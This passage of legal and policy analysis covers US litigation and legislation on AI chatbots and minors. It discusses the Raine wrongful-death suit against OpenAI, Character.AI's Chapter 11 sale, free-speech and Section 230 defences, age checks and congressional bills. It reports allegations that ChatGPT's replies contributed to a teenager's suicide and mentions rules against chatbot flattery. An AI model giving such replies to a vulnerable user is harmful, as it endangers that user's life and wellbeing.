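The Raines' suit, filed in August 2025, claims wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. A jury could accept that figure and still find the product defective, because the family's complaint is about ChatGPT's other replies.

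On 30 January 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy ordered courts to handle the Raines' suit together with others against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 and notes that Murphy paused them until a trial judge took over. The cases are now centralised in San Francisco, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. Coordination lets the families share evidence and gives both sides one set of preliminary rulings, but it can delay a case that was close to trial.

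Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. By early December 2026, the Raines' case had apparently reached neither a trial nor a ruling on OpenAI's main defences.

One of those defences may depend on whether a company must act on what a user confides. In a Florida suit over a university shooting, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Adam's Law will partly settle that question for suicidal children by requiring an operator to act once it determines that a threat is credible and imminent.

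### What the bankruptcy leaves for claimants

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. In its court papers, the company blamed high costs and potential legal liabilities. The costs alone might have been enough to bankrupt it. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats 404 Media's report that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August.

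A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most private lawsuits against the company. Families with unresolved claims must instead seek a share of its remaining money, normally after secured lenders and bankruptcy costs are paid. If $10 million remained to cover $200 million in valid claims, each family would get 5% of its claim. Families who settled in January would also have to claim any money the company still owed them. Insurance may cover some of the loss. The halt doesn't automatically protect other defendants, so Google's wealth matters a great deal to anyone still suing.

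Kentucky's suit can probably continue despite the bankruptcy, because the halt on lawsuits has an exception for governments enforcing safety and consumer laws. But Kentucky would have to collect any penalty through the bankruptcy case.

The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that the bidding ended with Smirks and Pangs Acquisition offering more than $32 million in cash and other consideration for the app, brand and AI models, and Disney offering $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets. Dupré (2026) identifies the investment firm Octave Advisors as the backer of Smirks and Pangs in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The sales still need court approval at a hearing due on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around 31 December.

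The company is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, families generally couldn't sue the buyer over injuries from before the sale, but the buyer would be responsible for how it ran the chatbot afterwards.

In November, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale over children's privacy. The company says it will not transfer any under-18s' accounts to the buyer. But Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes an earlier notice in which states argued that the company had probably recorded many minors as adults because its age checks were weak. If so, those minors' chats could still be part of the sale.

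The states also pointed out that Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors is voluntary, so a buyer could reverse it. This is a strong argument for putting such safeguards into law, because a statute would also bind a new owner.

### Whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, including speech by companies. Operators can argue that they express themselves through how they train a chatbot. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court found that social networks express themselves when they choose which posts to show. The obvious reply is that nobody at OpenAI chose, or even read, the individual sentences its chatbot sent to Adam Raine.

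The argument from users' rights is stronger. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive foreign political mail without having to ask the post office for it, whether or not the sender had free-speech rights. A teenager asking a chatbot about contraception or religion has a similar interest in the answer. Lawmakers should therefore expect courts to protect many chatbot replies, at least on the basis of users' rights.

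Free-speech protection has limits, and a statute's verb can affect whether a court upholds the law. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide but kept the ban on assisting it. That case concerned a man writing to adults, and a rule about a commercial product's replies to children should be easier to defend. Still, the decision suggests that New York's ban on facilitating suicide may be safer in court than California's rule against encouraging it.

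### When a feature rule is really a content rule

When a law restricts speech because of the speech's content, American courts normally require the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way, and few laws survive that test. A law that restricts speech regardless of content need only serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

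| Duty in Adam's Law | Depends on what the chatbot says? | Main argument for it |
|---|---|---|
| Time limits, memory and notifications off | No | It applies equally to algebra and role-play |
| Crisis referral | Yes, it requires a message | The message is short, factual and may save a life |
| No claims to be human | Yes | It prevents deception |
| No obscene material | Yes | The First Amendment doesn't protect obscenity |
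| No excessive flattery | Yes | It may reduce dependence, though the evidence is thin |

Critics say that even rules on features can interfere with speech. In Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, said of a federal bill that government can't "redesign the architecture of the places we use for speech". Companies could also argue that Adam's Law singles out chatbots capable of meeting social needs, a capability that may depend on what the chatbots say.

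The nearest guide is litigation over California's 2024 law on "addictive" social-media feeds. In September 2025 the federal appeals court for California, the Ninth Circuit, refused to block the law's limits on personalised feeds for minors in their entirety. But it blocked a rule hiding the number of "likes" on posts because it considered the rule a restriction on content. A trial judge had earlier blocked the law's limits on notifications, partly because many other apps could still send them. Adam's Law has the same weakness, since it stops notifications from companion chatbots but not from games.

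The risk assessment could also face a challenge. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit found that California's Age-Appropriate Design Code probably violated the First Amendment by making companies report on, and reduce, the risk of children seeing harmful content. Adam's Law is easier to defend because it concerns a company's own product and doesn't require the company to file the assessment with the state. But the company would still have to judge what its chatbot says in order to assess psychological harm.

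The flattery rule looks most vulnerable because it is both vague and content-based. The legislature made the provisions of Adam's Law severable, so a court could strike down this rule and leave the rest of the law in force.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so it protects a social network when a user posts a lie. The protection doesn't cover information that the service helped to create, and a chatbot operator's system composes each reply. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the lawmakers who wrote Section 230, have said it wasn't meant to protect generative AI.

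OpenAI nevertheless raised a Section 230 defence in the Raines' case. The defence is more plausible when a chatbot repeats text from a website, or when a user wrote the character's instructions. Even then, the model usually chooses the words. Character.AI didn't use Section 230 in its motion to dismiss Garcia's suit, so Judge Conway never ruled on it.

Many claims concern a product's design rather than published information. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged dangerous driving, because the claim concerned the company's own design. The same reasoning would cover claims about a missing session limit or a broken parental alert.

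The two main defences also conflict. An operator that claims First Amendment protection by calling the replies its own speech will find it harder to argue that somebody else provided them.

### Whether age checks burden adults too much

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify users' ages. The Court treated the burden on adults as incidental to keeping children from material that states may deny them. States will cite the decision to defend chatbot age checks, but it applies much better to a sexual role-play app than to ChatGPT, because most of what people discuss with a general-purpose assistant is lawful for children too.

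If an operator applies the children's protections to everyone instead of checking ages, adults who don't prove their age face a two-hour daily limit. An adult user could object to that limit on grounds similar to those in a 1957 case, in which the Supreme Court struck down a Michigan law that restricted adults to reading only what was fit for children.

California can answer that it doesn't force operators to choose that option, and that its usual method uses only an age bracket from the phone. Much will depend on how many adults can use that signal and how many must show their face or a passport. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit found it too early to judge the age checks in the social-media law because the state had not finished its rules.

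### What Congress is considering

The House of Representatives passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act on 29 June 2026 by 267 votes to 117. According to Roll Call, it would require online platforms to adopt "reasonable policies" against harms such as sexual exploitation and drug sales, and to provide parental controls for AI chatbots. A late compromise negotiated by Frank Pallone, a Democrat, would allow states to pass stricter laws.

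In August, a Senate committee advanced four competing proposals on addictive design and AI chatbots, Law360 reported. They include the Kids Online Safety Act, which contains a general duty of care. A different Senate committee had approved the GUARD Act, which would keep minors off AI companions, in April.

Other proposals would make it easier for families to sue. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that Senators Hawley and Durbin have attached a measure on lawsuits by sexual-abuse victims to the Senate's annual defence bill. It would cover platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse. The senators have also introduced a ban on enforcing advance agreements to use private arbitration when a minor is harmed online. The ban could matter a great deal for chatbots, because an arbitration clause in an app's terms can keep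 a claim, and the evidence behind it, out of open court.

The more serious threat to state laws comes from bills about AI in general. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Reuters report on a draft bill about catastrophic risks that would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so the bill's effect on child-safety rules was unclear. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to prepare a national framework that would override many state AI laws but leave lawful child-safety protections alone. An executive order can't override a state statute by itself. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

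### One national standard or many state rules

A single national standard would protect children in states that have passed no such laws. It would also spare companies from building different products for different states, which is expensive for a startup. Some differences also affect safety. Because New York's memory rule lacks California's safety exception, an operator would have to know which state a suicidal child was in before relying on that exception.

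The case for state rules is that states have already acted while Congress is still debating. State attorneys general also have experience suing technology companies. If a weaker federal law replaced state laws, children in California and New York would lose protections. Having different rules in different states also lets researchers compare their results.

The arguments favour a federal minimum that lets states go further, like the one in the House bill, at least until there is better evidence about which safeguards work. Congress could still override particular state rules that prevent an operator from protecting a child. By mid-November 2026 neither chamber's main package had become law, and any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.
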